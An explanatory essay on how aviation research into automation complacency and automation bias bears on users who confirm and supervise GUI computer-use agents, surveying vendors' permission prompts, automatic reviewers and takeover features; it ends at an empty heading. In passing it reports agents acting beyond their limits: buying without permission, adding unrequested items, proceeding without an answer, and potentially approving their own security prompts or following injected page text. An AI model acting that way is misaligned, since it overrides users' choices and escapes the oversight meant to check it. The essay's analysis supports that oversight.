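# What cockpit automation research predicts about how people confirm and supervise GUI agents

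## What do a pilot with an autopilot and a user of a GUI agent have in common?

A GUI (graphical user interface) agent, which many papers call a "computer-use agent", is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer or phone by reading the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. It can send messages, delete files and spend money, so its makers usually keep the user in charge by having them watch, approve certain actions in advance, or take over. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined people in a similar position for more than forty years, mostly pilots and control-room operators. It is still unclear how well their findings predict what users of agents will do. Some of the evidence comes from studies of GUI agents, some comes from studies of programmers who supervise coding agents (which write and run code and mostly do not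 work through the screen), and the rest is inference from aviation and other fields.

Suppose air traffic control clears a pilot at 7,000 feet to descend to 5,000. The pilot dials the new altitude into the autopilot, sets a descent rate of 500 feet per minute, presses a button, and watches the instruments while the aircraft descends and levels off. Now suppose a traveler types "move my Tuesday flight to Thursday morning, same fare class, one checked bag" into an agent. The agent opens the airline's site, finds the booking, picks a flight, and fills in the forms. At the payment page, it stops and asks the traveler to approve the charge. Google's *The new era of browsing* uses a similar example, an Expedia booking, to illustrate the pauses in Chrome's agent.

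The pilot and the user have both handed over the manual work but are still responsible for it. US regulators hold pilots responsible for the flightpath at all times, whatever the automation is doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing AI agents but get few of the tools they need to do it.

### The agent's loop

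A GUI agent works in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes one version for developers. A program sends the task to an AI model, which returns one or more actions, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The program performs them in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, repeating this until the model returns no more actions. In the rebooking, one turn might start from a screenshot of Thursday's flights. The model identifies the 9:40 as fitting the request and returns a click on its "Select" button, and the next screenshot shows the fare page.

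In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the same loop as a rule for choosing actions, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). The action at step t is aₜ, what the agent can observe then is oₜ, and its internal record of the task so far is hₜ. The user's goal is g (a Thursday flight), and the constraints are c (same fare class, one bag). The user supplies g and c, usually once and in a sentence or two, and the agent works out the rest step by step.

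A GUI agent observes only part of the software's state, and Chen and colleagues point out that the relevant state may be hidden, delayed or already out of date when the agent acts on it. The size of an action also doesn't indicate its consequences, since committing a payment and closing a cookie notice are both clicks. In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. A traveler supervising an agent therefore needs to look at the page to know whether the fare class is still the one they chose.

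The model acts through a surrounding program, which executes each action and can hold it back until the user agrees. But current models often return a batch of actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to check before every action in the batch. If the program checked only between batches, the user might be asked about a payment after it had been made.

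### The minimum about cockpits

Cockpit automation comes in parts that a pilot can often use separately. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces with motors called servos. In most small aircraft it controls pitch and roll, which is enough to hold an altitude or heading, or to climb and descend at a set rate. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, typically to hold a chosen speed. Without one, the pilot must set the power by hand. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook, describes a pilot who forgets to do this. The aircraft levels off with too little power, and the autopilot keeps holding the altitude the pilot selected until the wing stalls.

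The flight management system is an onboard computer that combines data from other systems to help the pilot control the aircraft's path. Pilots program a route into it, and when they couple it to the autopilot, the aircraft flies from one waypoint to the next.

At any moment the autopilot is in one or more modes, which determine what it holds or follows. During the descent to 5,000 feet, "vertical speed" is engaged and "altitude hold" is armed, meaning that it will take over at 5,000 feet without any action by the pilot. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows the active mode, and on many aircraft the armed one too; one design shows engaged modes in green and armed modes in white. If altitude hold was never armed, the descent looks normal until the aircraft goes below 5,000 feet. The FAA lists failure to arm that mode as the most common error pilots make in climbs and descents.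 The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines that pilots should check the annunciator after every change of setting. Researchers call a mistaken belief about the active mode "mode confusion" and have written about it extensively.

The Flight Safety Foundation wants pilots to be able to answer three questions at any time: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. The traveler could usefully ask the same questions about the agent. Pilots have instruments built to answer them, but the traveler has to rely on a browser window, the agent's progress messages, and memory of the original request.

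### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, explains the term as an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The report's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

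In its strict sense, the term requires the computer to close the control loop itself. The computer senses and acts on the world, with only "blanket authorization" and occasional adjustment from the supervisor. An autopilot qualifies because it reads altitude and heading from sensors and corrects for them. A GUI agent also qualifies because it uses each new screenshot to choose its next action. A chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send does not qualify, because it neither acts on the world nor senses the effects of its draft.

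Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. Sheridan's *Automation* adds diagnosing problems. Three jobs are enough to compare pilots with agent users.

Setting goals covers planning and instructing. The pilot enters 5,000, which the autopilot can interpret in only one way, whereas the traveler enters a sentence, in which "same fare class" doesn't specify how large a change fee is acceptable.

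The FAA describes monitoring as comparing the actual flightpath with the expected one. A pilot who has lost track of the plan can watch the instruments and still not be monitoring, because they have nothing to compare the readings with. The same is true of a traveler who watches a GUI agent move through booking pages but doesn't remember which flight should be on them.

Intervening means interrupting the automatic process. Pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, or select another mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, users could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop the task.

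Confirmation prompts, which halt an agent until the user approves or rejects an action, fit this scheme a little awkwardly. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, part of an online reference on aviation safety, explains a sequence that many pilot training programs teach: confirm, activate, monitor, intervene. The pilot confirms the selected mode before activating it, and the autopilot then runs until someone stops it. It does not halt a descent at 5,500 feet for the pilot to confirm 5,000 again. At the payment page, by contrast, the payment does not go through if the traveler does nothing.

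According to Mitchell and colleagues, the human role of preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, and the role of authorizing consequential actions comes from debates about autonomous weapons. An agent's user now has both roles, and is also the customer who wants the task done, such as changing a flight. So cockpit research on monitoring bears most directly on the user who watches an agent work. Research on alarms and warnings may be a closer comparison for the user who answers prompts. But an alarm usually goes off because a sensor has detected a condition, while many prompts appear because an action belongs to a certain category. OpenAI, for instance, advises developers to have the agent ask before it confirms any financial transaction, whether or not anything looks wrong.

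### Hits, misses and the base rate

Any check on an automated system, by a person or by another program, has four possible outcomes. Suppose the rebooking takes ten actions and the traveler reviews all of them. Two are wrong: the agent adds two checked bags when the traveler asked for one, and it selects a paid seat that nobody requested. Google warns of similar mistakes, including wrong quantities and purchases without permission, in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The traveler spots the seat but overlooks the extra bag, and also objects to a correct action after misreading the new departure time.

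| | Traveler objects | Traveler lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Action is wrong (2) | 1 hit | 1 miss |
| Action is right (8) | 1 false alarm | 7 correct passes |

The base rate is the share of actions that are wrong, here 2 in 10. The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that the traveler catches, 1 in 2. The false-alarm rate is the share of right actions that the traveler objects to, 1 in 8. The traveler judged eight of the ten actions correctly, but someone who approved all ten without reading them would also have been right about eight, while catching neither error. When errors are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate have to be reported separately.

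Rare errors also change what an objection is worth. With base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of objections that turn out to be justified is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

In the example this comes to one half. If the agent improves until only 2 actions in 1,000 are wrong, and the traveler stays as attentive as before, the traveler catches one of the two errors and raises about 125 false alarms. Fewer than 1 objection in 100 is then justified. The traveler checks as well as before, but almost all the effort now goes into actions that were fine. Cockpit automation poses the same problem because it is, in the FAA's words, "correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong".

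The same arithmetic applies to the agent's own prompts, counting prompts instead of objections. Say the product stops to ask about four of the ten actions, and the unrequested seat is the only wrong one among them. The base rate of wrong actions is then 1 in 4 among prompts, compared with 2 in 10 among all actions. The other wrong action, the extra bag, never triggers a prompt, so the user can't catch it by answering prompts carefully. By this count the other three prompts are false alarms, since they interrupted the user without changing anything. That label is slightly unfair, because many people like to be asked before they pay even when the amount is right.

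### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

Some work on agents already builds on the cockpit research. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a system for making GUI agents' work verifiable and recoverable. It assumes that people supervise worse when they only monitor passively, and gives users an editable view of the application's state instead of a record of steps to follow. Whether that assumption holds for agents depends partly on what "hold" means. One finding to consider, from experiments described later, is that people tend to catch a smaller share of an automated system's failures when the system rarely fails.

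A finding about pilots could carry over to agent users in three ways. The mechanism could be the same, so that agent users miss errors for the same reason pilots do, for example because long experience of a reliable system has taught them that checking rarely turns up an error, and their attention has moved to something else. It could be that only the direction of the effect carries over, so that users of a more reliable agent catch a smaller share of its errors, whatever the cause. Or the size of the effect could carry over, so that the drop in the share of errors caught in a flight simulator predicts the drop among people using an agent to rebook flights.

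If an effect has the same size in both settings, it also has the same direction, but neither match shows that the mechanism is the same. The traveler may have missed the extra bag because the payment prompt showed only a total price. In a table of hits and misses, this looks the same as inattention, but the remedy is a more informative prompt, and urging the traveler to concentrate would not help. A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee the same direction either, because another factor, such as the traveler's own money being at stake, may outweigh it.

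A designer choosing a remedy needs to know the mechanism, while one picking the better of two designs needs only the direction of the effect. Someone deciding whether a human approval adequately protects a bank transfer needs the size of the effect, which is the hardest to get. Sheridan and Hennessy worried that, even within their own field, small laboratory tasks can leave out critical conditions and produce results that are difficult to generalize to full-scale operations. They also considered experienced subjects essential for research on supervisory control. A traveler using a browser differs from a pilot in a simulator in machine, task and training, so a percentage from a cockpit experiment is weak evidence for a percentage about payment prompts. It is better evidence that the effect will go in the same direction, particularly where studies of agent users find the same cause.

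## When do GUI agents stop and ask their users?

GUI agents handle the payment page differently. ChatGPT's browser agent asks in the chat before it pays. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, so the user has to finish the booking by hand. Gemini in Chrome pauses, as in Google's Expedia example. A company's Microsoft Copilot Studio agent may email an employee for a yes or no, but Microsoft doesn't promise this. Most of these rules come from the makers' help pages, which describe how the products are meant to behave.

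Some prompts come from the program around the model, so they appear every time their condition is met, even if a malicious page has misled the model. Others appear only if the model judges its next action to be risky. Makers rarely say which kind a prompt is, but their wording can suggest it. Anthropic writes that Claude "can only control apps you've approved", which sounds like a rule in the software. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT is "designed to request confirmation" before a payment, which sounds like it depends on the model's judgment.

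### Permission to enter a site or an app

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a computer separate from the user's. By default, it asks before opening any website for the first time. The user can switch to "Auto approve", which replaces this fixed rule with a model's judgment. ChatGPT then checks the address and asks only if it looks unsafe. The user can also choose "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against.

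On the desktop, agents ask about apps instead of sites. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can operate Mac apps through the screen. It asks before using each new app, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026), and the user can mark an app "Always allow". OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains where users of the ChatGPT desktop app can find the list of always-allowed apps and remove apps from it. OpenAI also prevents Codex from operating terminal apps or Codex itself, authenticating as an administrator, or approving the computer's own security and privacy prompts. An agent that could click "Allow" in those prompts could give itself access the user never granted.

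Claude follows a similar rule when it controls a desktop in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude asks before using each application, and Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. But if Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

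Users approve a site before the agent acts on it, which limits the mistakes this approval can prevent. The traveler approves the airline's site before the agent has chosen a flight or added a bag. OpenAI therefore treats site access and consequential actions separately, so the agent still asks about the payment after the user has allowed the site.

### Confirmation of a consequential action

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask before any action that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment. Its help page doesn't specify what the question must show, so a prompt that gave only a total price would seem to comply. The sign-in prompt is more specific and shows the user the website's address and a preview of the form. A separate review model checks the request for signs of phishing before the prompt appears. The user can inspect the live page before typing anything, and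 the password goes to the remote browser without passing through the model.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits some actions even if the user agrees to them, including purchases, financial trades and creating accounts. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations, enter potentially sensitive information or delete things permanently. The guide still prohibited permanent deletion in late August 2026, but by mid-November it allowed it if the user agreed.

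Everything else depends on the supervision mode, which sets how much the agent does alone. In "Manual" mode, Claude asks before each action, and in the newer side panel the user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". If the user chooses the first option, Claude no longer asks before every step on that site, but it still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information. In "Skip" mode, Claude acts without pausing or running an automatic check, except for actions that always need permission.

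On the desktop, the limits on consequential actions depend more on training. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, deleting files and handling sensitive data, but warns that Claude may occasionally do these things anyway. Yet Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Claude always asks before it permanently deletes files, in any mode. This probably refers to Cowork's own file tools, because Anthropic contrasts file operations, which go through permission checks, with computer use, which has no sandbox between Claude and the screen. The deletion prompt may therefore not appear when Claude empties the trash by clicking on it.

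Microsoft is the most candid about how unreliable these prompts can be. Its preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents, attributes requests for human review to "probabilistic AI model behavior". A request may not appear when a person would have wanted one, or may appear when none was needed. Microsoft tells companies not to rely on these requests as a fail-safe. Google's warning about purchases without permission suggests that Gemini's pause at the checkout can also fail.

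Copilot Studio sends the reviewer an approval request as an Outlook email. The email names the agent and the tool, links to the activity, gives a deadline and has a text box for typing "Yes" or "No". The reviewer can also answer from a card in the activity panel. The reviewer is usually the person who built the tool rather than the user who gave the agent its task, and may have to open the link to find out what the agent was doing.

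None of these help pages gives the rate at which an agent asks when it should, which limits how many errors the user can catch. Let r be the share of wrong consequential actions that trigger a prompt, and h the share of those prompts on which the user catches the error. Confirmation then stops r × h of these errors. If an agent asked about 9 in 10 and the user caught half of those, 45 percent would be stopped, and even a perfectly attentive user would miss the 1 in 10 that triggered no prompt. A rate measured on ordinary tasks may overestimate r, because the same misreading can cause both the error and the failure to ask. For example, an agent that mistakes "Confirm and pay" for a link to a summary page would click it without asking.

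Published work on agents often omits the checkpoints where an agent stops. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Agents' access to tools was clear in 40 documents, but the placement of checkpoints was clear in only 6. They chose documents with unusually rich technical detail, so vague documents are unlikely to explain the gap. But they measured only what the documents disclose, and a product may have checkpoints that aren't described publicly.

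### Automated review as the default

Anthropic has moved most of its users away from approving each step. In "Auto" mode, an automated reviewer checks each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the reviewer keeps blocking its actions, Claude goes back to asking permission for every step.

Auto became the default for new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on August 14, 2026, for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the default would reach "most Claude apps" the following week, on Pro, Max and Team. The update doesn't list the apps, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives the defaults for the new interface that merges chat with Cowork. Auto is the default there on Pro,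 Max, Ultra and Team plans, and Manual is the default on Enterprise plans. In that interface, Auto applies to connectors (direct links to services such as Gmail), plugins, the browser built into the desktop app, Claude in Chrome, and some other actions such as fetching websites.

This changed little for Claude in Chrome, because its Cowork side panel already used Auto by default in August. The list omits desktop control. Anthropic warns that Claude clicks and types there "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools", although it does scan for prompt injection, meaning text planted in a page, file or message to redirect the agent. So when Claude works most like a person at a computer, it asks the user about each app, but few questions are guaranteed after that.

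Anthropic justified the new default with data from coding sessions, in which users approved almost every prompt. It still recommends Manual for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar sites and tasks where a mistake would be hard to undo.

Auto also changes what a prompt means. In Manual mode, Claude asks because it is about to act, and nearly all of its actions are fine. In Auto, many of the remaining prompts follow a block, so a larger share of them should involve harmful actions, and they work more like alarms. But the reviewer checks mainly for dangers such as prompt injection and data leaving the user's control, so it could easily let through overreach, meaning an action beyond what the user asked for, such as adding an extra checked bag.

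### Plans, live watching, takeover and later review

Current agents let people supervise them in five ways: confirming steps, previewing a plan, watching live, taking over, and reviewing the work afterwards.

Claude in Chrome's older side panel, which is still used at companies that haven't enabled the new one, shows a plan before work starts. The plan lists the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes, and Claude needs further permission to depart from it. A traveler booking a flight could spot the wrong airline in the plan, but not an extra bag that Claude adds later. The newer panel has no plan to approve, though Claude may ask a question or two about what the user wants before it begins.

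OpenAI used to require users to watch its agents live in some situations. Its earlier browser agent had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it on certain sites, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now lists that agent as no longer available. OpenAI's Atlas browser paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Spur, a seller of customer-messaging software, reports that OpenAI began winding Atlas down in July 2026.

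The cloud browser that replaced ChatGPT agent for web tasks has no documented requirement that the user watch it. It keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and waits when it needs an answer. Codex can operate a locked Mac with its screen off. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows while the user does something else. Anthropic advises people to stay close to tasks with real consequences, but the software doesn't check that they do. Research on pilots who monitor continuously describes how a careful user might supervise these products, but they are designed for users who come back when called.

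Depending on the agent, users can step in by taking full control or by replying in text. ChatGPT asks the user to take over if it gets stuck, and sends a link to the remote browser on request. When a user stops Claude on the desktop, Claude gives back control of the screen. The request that a Copilot Studio reviewer receives accepts only a written reply.

| Agent | Prompt that software appears to enforce | Prompt that depends on a model's judgment | Takeover |
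|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Each new site, by default | Bookings, payments and other commitments | Link to the remote browser |
| Claude in Chrome | Each action, in Manual mode | Actions the reviewer blocks, in Auto mode | In the user's own browser |
| Claude on the desktop | Each new app | Signs of prompt injection | Stop Claude and use the screen |
| Copilot Studio | None documented | Whenever the model seeks confirmation or information | Text reply only |

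Products also differ in what they do when nobody answers. A Copilot Studio agent stays paused until the deadline, then stops for good. The retired ChatGPT agent sometimes went ahead when the user gave no feedback, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

Users who review an agent's work afterwards rely on what the agent leaves behind. OpenAI tells users to check the result and its sources, Anthropic keeps a page of past runs for scheduled tasks, and Microsoft gives the tool's maker detailed logs. These records may lag behind work done through the screen. In Codex, for example, changes made through a desktop app may not appear in the review pane for code changes until they are saved to disk and tracked by the project. Users also can't take back a payment or a sent message by reviewing a record of it.

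### What users wanted to control

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight practitioners to build a list of 21 design considerations. They then ran a Wizard-of-Oz study with 20 employees of a large technology company. Each participant typed requests to what seemed to be a browser agent, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. Participants could watch the page and press a button to interrupt.

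Half of the participants booked vacation rentals and the rest shopped online. Each participant had six tasks. In the first four, the request was ambiguous, the agent worked smoothly, the agent got stuck in a loop, or the agent appeared to run normally but selected the wrong option. The last two were a purchase and a message to another person. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers sorted 612 of their remarks by topic.

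The remarks covered every type of control on the list: stopping the agent or taking over, giving permission before high-impact actions, editing the plan, and dealing with errors. Participants disagreed about when the agent should ask. Some were happy for it to settle an ambiguity itself if a wrong guess would make little difference, but one of them objected that in an earlier task it had chosen between two completely different products. Another participant, who was still exploring, didn't want it to guess at all, since they might never learn that the other product existed. People with a specific goal expected the agent to finish the job and report back at the end.

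Products mostly have agents ask before certain kinds of action, such as visiting a new site or making a payment. These participants cared more about how different the result of a wrong guess would be from what they wanted. By that standard, the traveler's agent could choose between two similar Thursday morning flights without asking, but should stop and ask, well before any payment, if the only seat left is in another fare class.

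The participants also wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen at all times. One said that this gave "a perception that human still have control". But all of them already knew something about such agents, and they were watching closely because a researcher had asked them to. Their preferences in a single session are weak evidence of how many questions they would tolerate, or how much they would watch, in daily use.

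## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Aviation analysts were writing about complacency long before anyone measured it. NASA collects confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and by 1976 its analysts had a code for "complacency". The coding manual, quoted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes it as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Researchers now use "automation complacency" more narrowly, to mean checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant and missing failures as a result.

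*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of a China Airlines flight. In 1985, one engine of a Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific while the autopilot was holding altitude. The captain was preoccupied with the engine and trusted the autopilot to keep the aircraft steady. The autopilot did so until it could not correct any further. The aircraft then rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

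Incident reports can't show how common such lapses are, because nobody files a report when a pilot looks away and nothing fails. These reports are also poor evidence of cause, since the analyst already knows what the pilot should have been looking at. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tried to produce complacency in a laboratory, using a simulated air traffic control task with and without a computer aid, but found no clear effect.

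### The gauge experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, succeeded in inducing complacency by giving people more to do. They tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulation in two experiments. In the main experiment, participants had to keep a moving target centered with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervise a program that monitored the engine gauges, all at the same time.

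The 1992 report details what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted away from the center. Usually the program detected this, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but had also told them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

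For half of the participants, the program's reliability stayed constant, with the program catching 14 of every 16 faults for some and 9 of 16 for others. For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 33 percent of the program's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. The gap became clear after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. When a program worked well for ten minutes and badly for the next ten, its supervisors never settled on a view.

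More surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant program caught 14 faults in 16 or only 9. The simulation gave no feedback when a participant missed a failure, and the fault went away after ten seconds, so a person who checked too little also saw too little evidence that they should check more. Someone who caught a third of the worse program's failures would have seen it fix nine faults and fail on two or three, so it would have looked about 80 percent reliable when it was really 56 percent reliable.

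The effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task. Participants then detected nearly every failure, whether the program's reliability was constant or not. So they were able to see the failures, and they missed them because they were also doing something else.

A complacent supervisor with good automation can catch about as many faults as an attentive supervisor with poor automation. If the program catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 14.7. If the program catches only 9 and the person catches 82 percent of the rest, the total is also about 14.7.

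These were small groups of people with little practice. The constant-reliability half had only about six people at each level, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the levels. People also differ in how prone they are to the problem. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a study of 40 undergraduates doing a similar set of tasks. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency were worse at spotting failures. They were also worse at the joystick task, so they weren't doing better on one task by neglecting the other. Questionnaire scores also correlated at about 0.6 with proneness to boredom and about 0.7 with a measure of everyday lapses of attention.

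### When failures are rare

Even the better program in that experiment missed a fault every five minutes, which would be intolerable in an aircraft. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people who also had to manage the joystick and the fuel noticed the failure. They did worse when it came near the end of the session than near the start.

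Later experiments suggest that reliability does matter when studies test a wider range of reliability levels or larger groups. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people who were not pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training, then had them supervise automation at one of three reliability levels. High, constant reliability increased complacency. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also found that monitoring got worse as the system got more reliable. The earlier finding about rare failures is based on these results, which are reasonably consistent, although the studies mostly use the same family of simulations.

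Older research on rare targets helps explain why people stop checking automation that usually works. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat as baggage screeners do. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped searching sooner. The task involved no automation, so the rarity of targets is enough to make people miss a larger share of them.

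The other concerns vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. Participants watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Within half an hour, they were missing more of them. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, says that operators of automated systems face the same problem whenever the equipment malfunctions or something unusual happens. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes the view of the psychologist Joel Warm and colleagues that better displays don't solve this, because automation still turns people from controllers into monitors. In one of their drone simulations, people became worse at detecting threat warnings over about 32 minutes.

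The result for people who had only the gauges to watch is reassuring, but they saw a failure every few minutes, which gave them a reason to keep looking. The vigilance studies suggest that when a system almost never fails, even the attention of someone with nothing else to watch will probably drift.

### More automation, harder falls

Automation can improve by becoming more reliable or by doing more of the work. Researchers call the second the degree of automation, and it rises when a system takes over a later stage of a task or gives the person less control within a stage. A site that highlights Thursday flights in the right fare class analyzes information, while an agent that picks a flight and books it also chooses and carries out an action. GUI agents are therefore near the top of the scale.

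Automation that does more helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. Wickens calls this the "lumberjack" effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves.

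In the six experiments where the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action, the second figure was −0.90. This is weaker evidence of a problem with agents than its size suggests, because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The breakdown figures also mix complacency with other problems, such as rusty skills and losing track of the situation.

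Wickens describes an experiment that is easier to interpret. People steered a simulated robotic arm, either by hand, with an orange line on the screen showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had hours of practice with perfect automation and then six good trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the path led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot had given the best results until then, but it gave the worst on this trial. The line alone had helped on the earlier trials and did very little harm when it was wrong, presumably because people still had to steer and therefore look where the arm was going.

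Researchers disagree about how far this extends to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from experiments like these, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. They did not find the trade-off when professional operators worked in simulations of nuclear plant control. In cars, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation switched on, and others didn't (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

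### Following the machine

Complacency is a failure to look. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a related problem they called automation bias, in which people rely on what an automated aid reports, or doesn't report, instead of looking at the other evidence in front of them. It causes omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the traveler doesn't notice the second checked bag on the page because the agent didn't mention it. It also causes commission errors, in which the person follows the aid's recommendation even though other information shows it is wrong. For example, the agent proposes the 9:40 as a Thursday flight, and the traveler approves it even though the calendar beside it shows "Wednesday".

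In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who did a simulated flight task with and without a mostly reliable monitoring aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though they knew that the gauges were always right.

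Professional pilots also fail to check automation that usually works. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) sent airline pilots a false message about an engine fire while the other indicators showed no fire. The pilots who received the message shut down the engine, and some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Telling some pilots beforehand that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors.

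Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. The last claim is slightly too strong. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors, though not their omission errors. This may be because a recommendation can remind people of the training, and they get no such reminder when the aid doesn't flag a problem.

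People may learn more from seeing automation fail than from being warned that it can. In the gauge experiment, people monitored the program better when its reliability varied. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people also monitored automation better when the system sometimes handed the task back to them.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

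Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object that "complacency" is an everyday term used as if it were scientific. People define it by substituting another label, such as "overconfidence", without identifying a measurable process. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that the pilot missed the failure, complacency can't explain the miss. Such explanations are also hard to refute, because an investigator can apply the word to almost any accident after the fact.

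Calling behavior complacent is also "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as Moray and Inagaki (2000) wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations. They argued that nobody can look at everything all the time, so even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show that someone was complacent, a researcher has to know how often that person should have looked.

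Parasuraman and other researchers answered that such concepts can be measured and are supported by a large body of experiments. But they were mainly defending trust, mental workload and situation awareness, so complacency needs its own evidence. The gauge experiment mostly provides it, because the researchers predicted which group would miss more failures and could have been wrong. However, they counted key presses rather than glances, so the experiment shows that constant reliability leads to missed failures but doesn't directly show that people looked less.

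The experiment also partly answers Moray and Inagaki. If the constant-reliability group had sensibly directed its attention elsewhere, it should have done better at the joystick or the fuel task. But the other group caught far more failures and did no worse at either task, at least not by a margin that groups of this size could reveal.

The objection seems right for accident reports. Calling a user complacent adds little to the fact that they missed something, and it encourages scolding them. The experimental finding is more useful because it identifies conditions that a designer can change.

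### When it makes sense not to check

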